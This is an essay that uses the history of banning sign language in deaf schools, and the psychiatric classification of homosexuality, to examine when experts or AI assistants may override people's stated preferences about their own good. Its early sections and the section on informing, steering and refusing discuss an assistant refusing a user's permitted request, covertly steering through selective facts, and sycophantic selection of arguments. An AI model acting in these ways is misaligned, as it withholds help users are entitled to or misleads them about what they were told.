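# When Experts Were Wrong About Other People's Wellbeing, and What AI Assistants Should Learn

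## Wellbeing, preferences and professional consensus

Doctors, teachers and social workers form views about what is good for the people in their care, and those people sometimes disagree. Usually the disagreement concerns one patient or pupil, but occasionally a whole profession has been wrong about what a group needed and acted on its view over the group's objections. The best-documented case is oralism, the practice of teaching deaf children through speech and lip-reading alone, which spread through schools after 1880 and drove out signing. A similar conflict now comes up in conversations with AI assistants, which hundreds of millions of people consult about their health, money and families.

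*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that chatbots should owe their users the kind of loyalty a trustee owes a client. It gives the example of a user who asks an assistant for tips on the best vape. Vaping is probably bad for the user, so an assistant loyal to the user's interests might refuse, even though the user wants a vape. The assistant often can't tell whether the user is fourteen, or is fifty and hoping to quit smoking a pack a day.

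A stated preference is what a person says they want. Inferred wellbeing is someone else's estimate, whether a doctor's or a machine's, of what would be good for that person. Overriding a person means acting on that estimate against their stated preference. Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, which matters here because their theories differ on how far people can be mistaken about their own good.

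### What makes a life go well

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Under hedonism, the best-known mental-state theory, wellbeing depends only on how a life feels from the inside, measured as pleasure minus pain. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that would give its user any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism on that example alone. People get more pleasure from activities they believe matter for their own sake, so a hedonist can explain why the machine repels them.

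On a mental-state theory, a person knows best how they feel now, but not necessarily what causes them to feel that way. Whether vaping will leave someone happier at sixty is an empirical question, and a doctor with good data may predict the answer better than that person can.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted them because choices are easier to observe than pleasures. The simplest version counts only what a person wants at the moment. It fails in the case of a furious boy who holds a gun to his own head, wanting to pull the trigger, because his mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. Desire theorists therefore count desires across a whole life. But Derek Parfit imagines a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict then satisfies. If satisfied desires simply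 add up, this addiction makes the addict's life better. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life solves that problem, but not the case of an orphan monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and turns down work as a cook or gardener outside because he has no conception of either. The informed version responds that the best life is the one a person would want if they knew the facts. It still implies that counting the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns is the best life for John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and wants to do that above all.

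Desire theories give people the most say over their own good. In the wellbeing chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Tomašev, Ktena, Manzini and colleagues take them to imply that each individual ultimately decides what makes their life go well. But each attempt to repair these theories gives some of that authority away. If only informed desires count, for example, someone has to work out what a person would want if they knew more, and it is seldom that person who does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on the informed-desire view, the person must actually have the desire. Giving people something they would want if informed, but do not want, therefore satisfies no desire of theirs. An expert who insists that it benefits them anyway is relying on an objective-list theory instead.

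Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, a person can know all the facts, reason well, and still be wrong about their own good. Critics call this élitist. Some defenders reply with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Others put autonomy on the list, so that overriding a person's choice sacrifices one of that person's goods for the sake of another.

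None of these theories settles who may decide how a person lives. As the encyclopedia points out, someone could hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still believe that nobody may interfere with how others live. They could think opera is better for people than television, whether or not people enjoy it, and still let them watch what they like. Whether an expert knows better is a separate question from whether the expert may act on that knowledge, but it is easy to assume that a yes to the first means a yes to the second.

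### What an assistant could aim at

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals, so researchers have had to ask which goals those are. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six candidates and finds problems with each.

| Target | What the assistant does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally says | Literal obedience misfires: King Midas got exactly the touch he asked for |
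| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend irrational, misinformed or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Full information and good reasoning are compatible with self-harming aims |
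| Interest or wellbeing | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | It does not settle trade-offs between people, or what anyone is entitled to |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines that | Someone has to choose the values, and people disagree about them |

Stated preferences belong in the top two rows. Revealed preferences are less reliable than they seem. Buying something takes more commitment than saying you want it, but any behaviour fits many different sets of wants. Someone might buy a vape because they want nicotine, want to give up cigarettes or want to look older. Observed choices also provide little evidence about what people would want in an emergency, since few people ever face one. And people who have had few options may have learned to want little, a problem known as adaptive preferences.

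Inferred wellbeing is an attempt at the fifth row. Gabriel sees much to recommend it, because people disagree less about the core of a good life (health, education, social relationships, autonomy, a sense of self-worth) than about what it is rational to want. That is probably true, but it gives an assistant little guidance. Teachers who forbade signing and deaf adults who objected could have agreed on the whole list and still disagreed about how to achieve it. Nor can anyone observe wellbeing directly. Estimates rely on proxies that are easier to observe, and even sensible proxies can be poor ones. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of people towards the end of life in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing. They call balancing short-term wishes against long-term wellbeing one of the most important open questions in designing assistants.

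Gabriel chooses the last row, because principles can combine direction by the user with objective limits. Gabriel's later talk, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), argued that aligning AI with human intentions, or making it "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when several parties have a stake, and rests on the wrong kind of justification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also gives preferences a smaller role, but for a different reason. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone values and should not be the target itself. If so, "I want a vape" and a table of health statistics are both evidence about the person's good, and an assistant has to judge how relevant each is to this case.

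Treating a wish purely as evidence ignores whose life it is. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI should actively support human flourishing, distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition" by who set the goal. A user who told the assistant last month to argue them out of nicotine has authorised some resistance if they say they want it today. An assistant that resists is then choosing between two of the user's own stated preferences. Without that instruction, it would be acting on someone else's idea of what is good for the user.

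### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without their consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do them good. Refusing to help with a burglary is therefore not paternalism.

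The standard example comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which an official sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him. Mill says the official may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". If harm is possible but not certain, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so the official should warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too agitated or absorbed to think.

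Joel Feinberg made this a principle for the law. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) reports his conclusion that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. This view is called soft paternalism. If the man on the bridge knows its condition and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) connects Feinberg's rejection of hard paternalism with a doctrine of personal sovereignty, which holds that competent adults have the right to run their own lives, even badly.

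An assistant's equivalent of briefly holding someone by the arm is to ask whether they already smoke and whether they know how much nicotine these devices deliver. Once the person has answered, soft paternalism gives no grounds for further intervention.

Its weak point is the word "uninformed". An expert who is sure of a view can treat any disagreement as proof that the other person has not understood, and then every override counts as soft. Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy help to resist this. A man who jumps from a window believing he will float to the ground is mistaken about the facts. Another jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, and if he is mistaken, it is about values. Correcting the first man's belief serves his own ends, whereas stopping the second replaces his ends with someone else's. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) draws a similar line.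 It counts paternalism as justified when the helper knows what the person would have chosen after informed and careful thought, by the person's own goals and values. Its example is someone too caught up in a conversation to choose with care. The paper expects such cases to be rare and warns against reading it as advice to build paternalistic machines.

### Inform, advise, steer, refuse

An assistant that only talks cannot seize anyone. Short of force it can still do four things with the vape request.

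An assistant can answer the question and state the risks. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison without violating anyone's liberty, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains. An assistant can also advise against the choice. *On Liberty* includes advice, instruction and persuasion in its short list of legitimate responses to conduct that concerns only the person engaged in it. Neither informing nor advising overrides the person's preference, since they still get what they asked for. A model principle in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training AI from a written specification of its behaviour, sets roughly this limit: make the risks clear, then respect the choice. It also rules out lecturing, rightly, because repeated warnings about nicotine burden a person's choice much as a tax does, and Mill held that a tax meant to discourage drinking differs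 only in degree from a ban.

Steering by selective presentation means saying only true things, chosen to lead the person to the decision the speaker wants. The assistant might describe three poor vapes, dwell on battery fires and put nicotine gum at the top of the list. This is a hidden override, because the person believes the assistant has answered their question.

The line between informing and steering is blurred because every presentation has some slant. For example, patients are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The encyclopedia's discussion of nudges, small changes in how choices appear, contains a workable test: would the person reject the influence if they knew of it, and would it then stop working? A warning label passes this test, but leaving out the good vapes does not.

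An assistant can also select arguments that favour what the user already wants. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analysed conversations between people and a chatbot, and found the chatbot 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's initial leaning than when it opposed it. Such selection doesn't override the user, but it makes their preference after the conversation less informed. Even so, according to the paper, a flattering reply may raise enough neglected considerations to improve the decision.

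When an assistant refuses a request because it thinks helping would be bad for the user, it openly overrides the user's preference. This has one advantage over steering: the user knows what has happened and can ask elsewhere. A shopkeeper who won't sell someone a vape barely restricts their liberty if there is another shop next door. But ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and a refusal trained into a system of that size works more like a regulation than like one shopkeeper's decision.

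### When a consensus counts as wrong

A professional consensus is a view that most recognised experts in a field share and that its institutions act on, so it can affect many people. A view is contested when a substantial part of the field, or of the people the view concerns, disputes it with evidence. A consensus can therefore be contested if many of the people those experts treat dispute it with evidence.

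Judging a past consensus wrong requires a standard, and the least controversial one is the profession's own aims. If a treatment did not produce its intended result, a critic can accept everything the profession believed about the good life and still call the treatment a failure. This standard misses cases where a profession achieved its aim but the aim itself was wrong. It can also mislead when a profession judged its work by a proxy, such as how clearly pupils spoke rather than how well they were educated.

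Later evidence, such as longer follow-up or a comparison with people who had different treatment, can expose harms that nobody thought to measure at the time. But researchers still have to choose which outcomes to measure, and that choice reopens the old dispute about wellbeing. Later evidence also doesn't settle whether the experts were to blame, because a consensus can be a fair reading of the evidence available at the time and still be wrong.

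The third standard is the considered verdict of the people treated, given after time has passed and they know what the alternatives were. On a desire theory this is close to direct evidence, and on any theory it is testimony from those who lived with the result. It can be distorted, because some people make peace with whatever was done to them and the worst harmed may be unable to answer. A finding of error is most secure when all three standards support it. When they conflict, a person's verdict deserves more weight the more they know about the alternatives, which is why the orphan monk's contentment proves so little. The man pulled back from the bridge may curse the official today and thank him next week. His thanks should count for more, provided he has since been shown the state of the bridge.

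## How schools for deaf children came to ban sign language

Schools for deaf children began in eighteenth-century Europe with two rival methods. The abbé Charles-Michel de l'Épée, who opened a school in Paris in 1760, taught through signs. He thought ideas were no more closely tied to spoken sounds than to written letters, so a deaf child could go straight from signs to written French. Samuel Heinicke, who opened a school in Leipzig in 1778, taught speech and called all other methods useless and pernicious. Teachers were still arguing over the "French" and "German" systems a century later. But in *Oralism* (2007), a history of deaf education in Scotland, Hutchison suggests that few schools had kept strictly to one of them.

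American schools for deaf children began by using sign language. Thomas Hopkins Gallaudet, who could hear, and Laurent Clerc, a deaf Frenchman, opened the American School for the Deaf in Connecticut in 1817. In *Words Made Flesh*, Edwards (2012) argues that American schools soon became bilingual, with teachers using sign language in class and teaching English through it. Because pupils boarded, the schools also brought large numbers of deaf people together for the first time, and a deaf community formed with its own language and customs. Edwards sees oralism mainly as a reaction to that community.

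### The case for speech

Most deaf children have hearing parents. Oralists offered those parents a child who could talk with the family, rather than one who came home from boarding school fluent in a language nobody else in the house understood. Susanna Hull, who ran a private school in London, argued at Milan in 1880 that deaf people who speak and lip-read can talk freely with others at home, in company and at church, while signers can talk only with the few who have learned to sign. The National Deaf Life Museum's *Assimilation Through Spoken English* records that oral teachers also expected their pupils to find more work.

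Some pupils did learn to speak. In 1885 the chairman of the Aberdeen school reported that he had conversed with one of the boys through lip-reading. Many deaf children had an advantage because they had heard speech before they lost their hearing or could still hear a little. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Deaf and Dumb* (1911) cites figures showing that, of 23,931 people who had attended American deaf schools by 1890, 59% had become deaf after birth. It also cites Dr Kerr Love's estimate that about one deaf person in four could hear speech to some extent.

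The oralists' chief opponent was Edward Miner Gallaudet, Thomas's son, who ran a college for deaf students in Washington and whose mother was deaf. Even he accepted, in *The Milan Convention* (1881), that speech was better than signs for pupils who could master it, provided the school had plenty of teachers and time. He wanted a combined system that used signs, finger-spelling, writing and speech as suited each child.

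Schools could teach speech without forbidding signing, so oralists had to justify the ban separately. Signs come far more easily to a deaf child, and oralists feared that a child who could sign would never do the years of drill needed to learn speech. As late as 1980, the historian Olive Checkland, who favoured the oral method, wrote that pupils rarely persevered with speech once they had learned finger-spelling. A teacher who allows only French in a French lesson reasons in much the same way, but those pupils already have a language to think in and to compare with French. A child born deaf to hearing parents usually arrived at school without one.

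Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, was the foremost advocate of oral teaching in the United States. The Disability History Museum's introduction to Bell's *Method Of Instruction Pursued With Helen Keller* (1899) describes two motives. Bell thought speech would help deaf people join American society. He was also alarmed by the deaf culture developing around the schools and by how often deaf people married each other, which he feared would produce more deaf children.

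The argument about marriage was not paternalistic, because it did not rest on the pupils' own good. The evidence also only partly supported it. The Britannica article reproduces results from Edward Allen Fay's survey of 4,471 marriages of deaf people. When both partners were deaf, 8.4% of the children were deaf, compared with 9.8% when one partner could hear, so marrying a hearing person made no obvious difference overall. Bell's case was stronger for people born deaf. When two of them married, about 26% of their children were deaf, compared with 12% when a person born deaf married a hearing person.

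Bell conceded more to signing than many of his allies did. He said that, leaving aside the need to learn English, "no language will reach the mind like the language of signs". Others thought signing was primitive. Emma Garrett, who taught deaf children in Philadelphia, called signs "barbaric" and argued that speech had survived because it was the fittest. Her argument sounded modern in the decades after Darwin, and Hutchison finds the same association of speech with science and progress in the records of Scottish schools.

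### The Milan congress

The congress that made oralism official met in Milan from 6 to 11 September 1880. Gallaudet, who attended on the losing side, published a detailed and angry account four months later. His attendance figures match those in other histories, but his claims about people's motives need more caution.

Planning for the Milan congress had begun in Paris in 1878, at a congress of 27 teachers, 23 of them French. The Pereire Society, which controlled the Paris congress, promoted the oral method and the memory of Jacob Pereire, an eighteenth-century teacher who had used it. Pereire's descendants, who owned a wealthy bank, funded the society generously. The Paris congress left the next meeting to a committee of twelve, eleven of them from France and most of them ardent oralists. Both deaf schools in Milan had switched from signs to speech about ten years earlier. The head of one,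 the abbé Giulio Tarra, became president of the Milan congress, and Pasquale Fornari, a leading teacher at the other, became its secretary.

Of the 164 delegates, 87 were Italian and 56 were French. Britain sent eight and the United States five. The two Milan schools alone had 46 seats. The Americans had a mandate from a conference of school principals and represented 51 schools with more than 6,000 pupils, which by Gallaudet's reckoning was more than all the other delegates represented together. Hardly anyone present was deaf. The British Deaf History Society puts the number at one or two, and other accounts put it at three or four. One of the deaf participants was James Denison, who ran a school in Washington and came with the American delegation.

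For two days before the opening, the Milan schools examined their pupils in public. The *Times* of London reported that the children answered every question aloud, without signing. Gallaudet saw the same sessions and thought they were exhibitions. The questions closely followed printed programmes, and some children began to answer before the examiner had finished asking. Teachers chose which pupils to question at length and which to pass over quickly. Nobody told the visitors which children had been born deaf and which had talked before losing their hearing, so visitors could not tell how much of a child's speech the school had taught.

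The programme covered buildings, teaching practice, methods and special questions, but the argument over methods took up almost all the time. Two Englishwomen, Hull and a Mrs Ackers, who had supervised her deaf daughter's education, read papers in favour of speech. Gallaudet proposed oral schools for children who could benefit from them and other schools for the rest. Tarra spoke for more than two hours on each of two successive days. He said he had used signs for years to teach religion but gave them up because his pupils took away only "grossly material images" instead of abstract ideas. A paper by Monseigneur De Haerne of Brussels, a respected defender of the combined system, went unread.

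After three days of debate, the congress passed two resolutions. In the first, it asserted the "incontestable superiority of speech over signs" for restoring deaf people to social life and giving them command of language, and said that schools should prefer the oral method. In the second, it said that using signs and speech together injured speech, lip-reading and "precision of ideas", and that schools should therefore prefer the *pure* oral method, which ruled out the combined system. The congress decided by vote whether signing harms speech, a factual question that schools could have tested by comparing similar pupils taught with and without signs.

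Deaf History - Europe's *Milan 1880* gives the votes as 160 to 4 on the first resolution and 150 to 16 on the second. Gallaudet gives no count but says the only opponents were the Americans and one Englishman, Richard Elliott, which would make six if every American voted. The second count also adds up to 166, two more than the number of delegates. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but no source disputes that the majority was huge.

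Some of that majority may not have believed what they voted for. Most of the French delegates belonged to a Catholic teaching order, the Brothers of St Gabriel, and Gallaudet reports that many of them said privately that teachers could not do without signs and that not all deaf children could succeed with speech. Near the end of the debate, the inspector of their schools announced his conversion to the pure oral method and thanked Eugène Pereire for paying for the brothers' journey. None of the brothers voted against the method. The convinced oralists were not entirely consistent either. Arthur Kinsey, who ran a training college for oral teachers near London, had written a paper for the congress proposing to keep signs for deaf children who also had "defective brain power", poor sight or weak constitutions. Fornari tried to have the congress define which signs oral teachers could use, but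 the more radical oralists thought this inconsistent with the name "pure oral" and did not support his motion.

Later resolutions set out how to make the change. Schools were to put new pupils in a speaking class, keep them strictly apart from older pupils who signed, and add another speaking class every year until the last signers had left. Each teacher was to have no more than ten pupils, and children were to start between the ages of eight and ten and stay for at least seven years. A child born deaf in a hearing family could therefore reach the age of eight with almost no language and then spend much of the school day learning to make sounds. Researchers now call the resulting harm language deprivation, meaning lasting damage from having no fully accessible language in early childhood.

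### Schools and teachers after Milan

The American delegates had voted against both resolutions, but the educators Horace Mann and Samuel Gridley Howe had been arguing for oralism in the United States since the 1840s. By the First World War, according to Edwards, American schools were teaching more than 80% of deaf children by the oral method, without any sign language. Oral teaching remained the standard there until the 1970s. Edwards draws on the historians Douglas Baynton and Susan Burch to explain why oralism won even though its results were not good. Oralists portrayed signing deaf people as foreigners in their own country and promised to bring them into the mainstream.

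Events in Scotland also give reason to doubt how much the Milan congress caused. No Scottish school sent a delegate. The Glasgow school had already adopted the oral method for new pupils in 1877, after a deputation was impressed by what it saw in England, and within two years three-quarters of its 117 pupils were learning that way. Edinburgh rejected the method in 1872, partly because deaf people disliked it, but adopted it in 1879. Pressure to go further increased after Milan, but Glasgow announced "very grave doubts" about giving up signs, and by 1886 it was using the combined system.

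The Scottish doubts came from experience. Glasgow's headmaster, a keen oralist, found that speech and lip-reading took eight or nine years to teach. Pupils could become proficient in signs in about six, and most of their families were too poor to keep them at school for longer. In 1883 Alexander Pender, head of the Aberdeen school, visited the oral school at Ealing, whose pupils included a nobleman's daughter and the children of a banker and a brewer. He called it "a system too expensive for the working man". He still taught articulation with some enthusiasm when he returned, and asked his governors for a hand mirror and a few bladders to strengthen the children's lungs. In the 1880s John Kerr, a government inspector, noticed that teachers at Glasgow spent so much time on lip-reading that they had to put off other subjects, which they could easily have taught in signs.

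Milan seems to have mattered most as an authority to quote. Gallaudet complained in 1900 that oralists everywhere still cited its twenty-year-old resolutions as if they were the ruling of a court of appeal. In France it had more direct effects. Lemos and Cristo (2025), in *Discurso e História da Educação de Surdos*, report that Ernest Dusuzeau, a deaf teacher at the national institute in Paris, and other deaf teachers lost their posts as a result of the positions taken at Milan. Hutchison says the resolutions in effect excluded deaf teachers from many institutions elsewhere. Deaf teachers had no obvious job under a pure oral system because they couldn't hear pupils' pronunciation to correct it. Dundee's school, whose founder and second head were both deaf, was an exception. Where deaf teachers left, schools lost the staff most likely to notice that a child was not following, and many pupils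 lost the only deaf adults they knew.

Speech was also a poor proxy for education. Anyone could hear whether a child talked, and a school could show off its best talkers to parents, governors and newspapers. Visitors would find it much harder to judge what the child knew or could read. The Britannica article said that "too many make speech in itself an end", when the pupil's command of English was what mattered, whether spoken, written or spelled on the fingers.

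When a child failed to learn to speak, teachers could blame the child. Glasgow's headmaster said that older pupils' vocal organs were "too rigid". At Aberdeen, the official report praised Pender's zeal and described the bodies and brains of his pupils as "none of the best". Gallaudet pointed out that Kinsey's exemption for children with defective brains or weak constitutions could excuse any number of failures. Some of these explanations were no doubt correct. But a school that explained all its failures this way could never discover that the method was at fault.

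### What deaf adults said

Deaf people protested early and repeatedly. In Germany 800 signed a petition, and in 1903 a petition in Britain and Ireland collected 2,671 signatures. The following year a congress of 570 deaf people in St Louis, many of them with degrees, resolved that an oral method which kept signs from children born deaf, even outside the classroom, "robs the children of their birthright". They asked that every teacher of deaf children, whatever the method, have a working knowledge of sign language, but they did not ask schools to stop teaching speech. The Britannica article calls deaf opinion around the world "practically unanimous" on the value of signs.

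The international congress held in Paris in 1900 had separate sections for deaf and hearing delegates. Dusuzeau presided over the deaf section, and the chief doctor of the institute that had dismissed him presided over the hearing one. Deaf delegates repeatedly asked for a joint session, or at least some part in the hearing section's deliberations, and were promptly refused each time. A hearing delegate named Bertrand came to tell them he was sorry. He said that they, as the people most concerned, were the only proper judges, but that the method adopted would be the one the hearing section recommended. There had also been two sections at Chicago in 1893, but deaf delegates had attended the hearing one, read papers there and had the proceedings interpreted for them.

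Gallaudet tried to stop the hearing section from voting on methods. He asked the congress to declare that it was not a representative assembly, since its members had simply chosen to come, and that its president should therefore accept no motions on methods. His proposal failed. Dusuzeau asked the congress only that schools not sacrifice signs, the natural language of deaf people, to speech.

In August 1912 more than a thousand deaf people from across Europe and America met in Paris to mark the 200th anniversary of de l'Épée's birth. *The Abbe De L'Epee and Other Early Teachers of the Deaf* (Holycross, 1913) describes how hearing people defended the pure oral method there through sign interpreters, because nobody in the audience could read their lips. The book says most people taught to speak gave up speech two or three years after leaving school. Holycross was a fierce partisan, and a stranger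 on a platform is harder to lip-read than a relative sitting close by.

An oralist could also have replied that only signers went to such gatherings. A woman who spoke well, had married a hearing man and worked in a shop had little reason to travel to Paris to defend signing, or to put her name to a petition. That is a fair objection to the word "unanimous", but not a reason to dismiss the protests. Many of the protesters had spent their childhood in oral schools and learned to sign properly afterwards, so unlike their hearing teachers, they had tried both. The petitioners' main complaint was that they could not follow what people said to them, and they were better placed than anyone else to know that.

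### What became of former pupils

The Milan congress had also declared that, after leaving school, pupils taught by the pure oral method did not forget what they had learned, used only speech with hearing people, and became better at speaking and lip-reading with practice. These claims were easier to check than the value of a way of life, and within thirty years there was evidence against them.

The Britannica article reports satisfactory results for 65% of former pupils taught by the manual method (signs and finger-spelling), 51% of those taught by the combined system, and only 20% of those taught orally, out of 403 in all. These figures did not come from a fair trial, so they are much weaker evidence against oral teaching than they appear. The writer had signed since infancy, called signs "as much our mother tongue" as English, and thought them the more beautiful language. Those loyalties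 could have influenced which results were judged "satisfactory".

Nobody had assigned the pupils to methods at random, either. Where a school offered more than one method, it tended to keep the children who could manage speech in the oral classes and teach the rest with signs, as Kinsey wanted to do with all deaf children. This sorting should have made oral teaching look better than it was, which makes the 20% figure more striking. On the other hand, a school that taught every child orally would have kept the children whom a combined school moved out of oral classes. A survey of former pupils could also easily miss the best speakers, who no longer mixed with other deaf people. The figures are good evidence that many orally taught pupils did badly, but weak evidence of how much better the same pupils would have done with signs.

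In about 1909, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, the French psychologists who devised the first practical intelligence test, sought out former pupils of oral schools in the Paris area and tried to talk to them. The former pupils could often exchange a few simple remarks with their families, but they could not hold a real conversation with strangers, and speech did not seem to have helped them find work. Binet and Simon concluded that oral teaching was a kind of luxury that raised spirits more than it produced practical results. Their sample was small, and they were outsiders to deaf education, but they tested what the oral schools had promised by talking with people who had not rehearsed.

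Gallaudet had earlier offered a single case on the other side, a man of about forty whom he interviewed in writing. The man was born deaf, had spent six years at the signing school in Hartford and had never learned to speak. He had worked in a shoe factory for eighteen years, earned good wages and had many hearing friends, a good number of whom had learned the finger alphabet to talk to him. Gallaudet chose this man, much as the Milan teachers chose which children to question, but the case still disproves Hull's claim that people educated through signs can talk only to other signers.

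### How the consensus broke

Oralism was at its height in Britain between 1945 and 1970, decades after these findings. Thomas Watson, who wrote a history of deaf education in Scotland in 1949, criticised the Scottish schools of the previous century for their "inertia of tradition", meaning their reluctance to give up signs. Hutchison reads the same record as sensible caution. In 1967 Watson was still advising teachers to discourage gesture.

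In 1960 William Stokoe, who taught English at Gallaudet College in Washington, refuted one of the oralists' main premises. He published an analysis showing that American signs are built from a limited set of parts: the handshape, the location and the movement. The parts mean nothing by themselves, just as single sounds don't in English, and changing one of them can produce a different word. "Summer", "ugly" and "dry", for example, have the same handshape and movement, but the signer makes them at the forehead, the nose and the chin. Tarra had believed that signs were crude pictures that could not carry abstract ideas. Deaf people had denied this for generations, and Stokoe's work let hearing specialists see the structure for themselves.

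When American schools began to use standard educational tests in the 1960s, they found that deaf high-school students read, on average, at the level of a hearing child in fourth grade, aged about nine or ten. In 1979, the British psychologist Reuben Conrad published a large study of deaf pupils leaving school in England and Wales at fifteen or sixteen, after a mostly oral education. Their typical reading age was about nine. Strangers found the speech of most profoundly deaf pupils hard to understand. After years of practice, the pupils could lip-read about as well as hearing children who had never had a lesson.

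This result is less surprising given that many sounds look alike on the lips, so a lip-reader has to guess, and guessing well depends on already knowing the language. Paddy Ladd, a deaf writer whom Hutchison quotes, estimates that at least 75% of lip-reading is guesswork. He describes a vicious circle in which deaf children need language to lip-read, but their schools expect them to learn language by lip-reading.

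Conrad's study is probably the most damaging evidence against oralism, because it measured what oral schools were trying to achieve. But it could not show how well the same children would have read if they had signed from infancy. Edwards notes that after oral teaching stopped being the standard in the 1970s, average reading in American deaf schools stayed at about fourth-grade level for the rest of the century. Either the ban does not explain all of the low scores, or the signing that schools brought back came too late in childhood, or in too poor a form, to make much difference. Later research on early signing and on cochlear implants, which give many deaf children some access to sound, bears on that question.

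The international congress took much longer to change its official position than most schools did. At Hamburg in 1980, a hundred years after Milan, speakers at the opening challenged the old resolutions. The delegates did not formally overturn them, but issued a recommendation that every deaf child has the right to flexible communication in whatever mode or combination of modes suits that child best. This was close to what Gallaudet had asked for at Milan. They also accepted the substance of his failed motion of 1900, that such a congress should not pass resolutions on teaching methods because its members were unlikely to represent their countries.

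At the 2010 congress in Vancouver, the organising committee and the deaf community of British Columbia wrote a joint statement that formally rejected the Milan resolutions and expressed deep regret for their effects. According to Deaf History - Europe, a committee member read it to an audience of about 750, who cheered, and the organisers then invited people to sign it.

The latest renunciation came on 11 July 2025, at the congress in Rome, but accounts differ about who made it. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Declaration of the 24th International Congress on the Education of the Deaf* (2025) says that the congress participants adopted it. The European Union of the Deaf's *Global Deaf Organisations Renounce 1880 Milan Resolutions and Champion Sign Language Rights* (2025) describes it as a joint declaration by the World Federation, the European Union of the Deaf and Italy's national deaf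 association. The World Federation's president told the opening session that the federation had drafted it and that participants could sign it at the closing ceremony. None of these accounts mentions a vote. It is safest to say that the three organisations issued the declaration at the congress and invited participants, and supporters anywhere in the world, to sign it.

The declaration "fully and unequivocally" renounces the Milan resolutions and blames them for language deprivation among generations of deaf children. It also says that deaf children have a right to their national sign language from birth, and it calls on governments to give their families free lessons. The president complained in a speech that some people at the congress in Rome still held to the ethos of Milan. Gallaudet's objection of 1900 applies to this congress too. The people who attend such a meeting have chosen to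 come, and their votes and signatures cannot establish how children learn. But the evidence had changed since 1880, and this time deaf people wrote the text.

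## Four other disputes and how they ended

Deaf people were right about signing, and most of their teachers were wrong. In two later disputes, the evidence also eventually supported gay people, who said they were not mentally ill, and women with breast cancer, who said surgeons were cutting away more than they needed to. But women who fought for bone marrow transplants to treat breast cancer were wrong about what the transplants would do for them. And many parents mistook the words of the adult holding their disabled child's hand for the child's own.

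### Homosexuality as a mental illness

In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association published its first official list of mental disorders, the DSM, and classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, traces this view to psychoanalysts who had broken with Freud. Freud regarded homosexuality as a kind of arrested development but not an illness, and doubted that treatment could change it. After his death Sandor Rado argued that it was a phobia of the other sex, caused by inadequate parenting. Other analysts claimed to have cured it, and their colleagues believed them, although nobody had properly checked the cures. Edmund Bergler, an analyst who wrote for the public, said he had no bias against homosexuals but called them "essentially disagreeable people".

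Psychiatrists drew these conclusions mainly from their own patients, and some theorists relied on studies of prisoners. Doctors who met gay men only when they were unhappy enough to seek treatment would naturally conclude that gay men in general were unhappy.

Gay people disagreed among themselves about the diagnosis. Some early organisations accepted it because it treated homosexuality as an illness rather than a sin, and they worked with doctors who offered cures. Others thought the diagnosis was a major cause of the contempt they faced. According to Making Gay History's *Dr. Evelyn Hooker*, a gay man, Sam From, told his former teacher, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker, that she had a responsibility to study gay men who were not patients. In 1953 she won a government grant to do so.

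In *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*, Hooker (1957) compared 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men, none of them in therapy, and paired them by age, IQ and education. The Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, supplied members and their friends, and most of the heterosexual men came through community groups. Each man took the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Clinicians then used the test to assess personality and to detect homosexuality. Hooker removed every identifying detail except age, put the 60 records in random order and gave them to two Rorschach experts, who rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted), with 3 as average. She then gave them the records again in matched pairs and asked which man in each pair was gay.

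One expert rated 22 of the gay men and 23 of the heterosexual men at 3 or better, and the other rated 22 and 19 that high. One expert chose correctly in 17 of the 30 pairs and the other in 18. Guessing would produce 15 correct choices on average, and 18 or more nearly one time in five. A third expert rated the men from stories they made up about pictures. Most of the gay men revealed that they were gay in at least one story, so he was not judging blind, but he also found no significant difference in adjustment. He said of one gay man's record, "If you want proof that a homosexual can be normal, this record does it."

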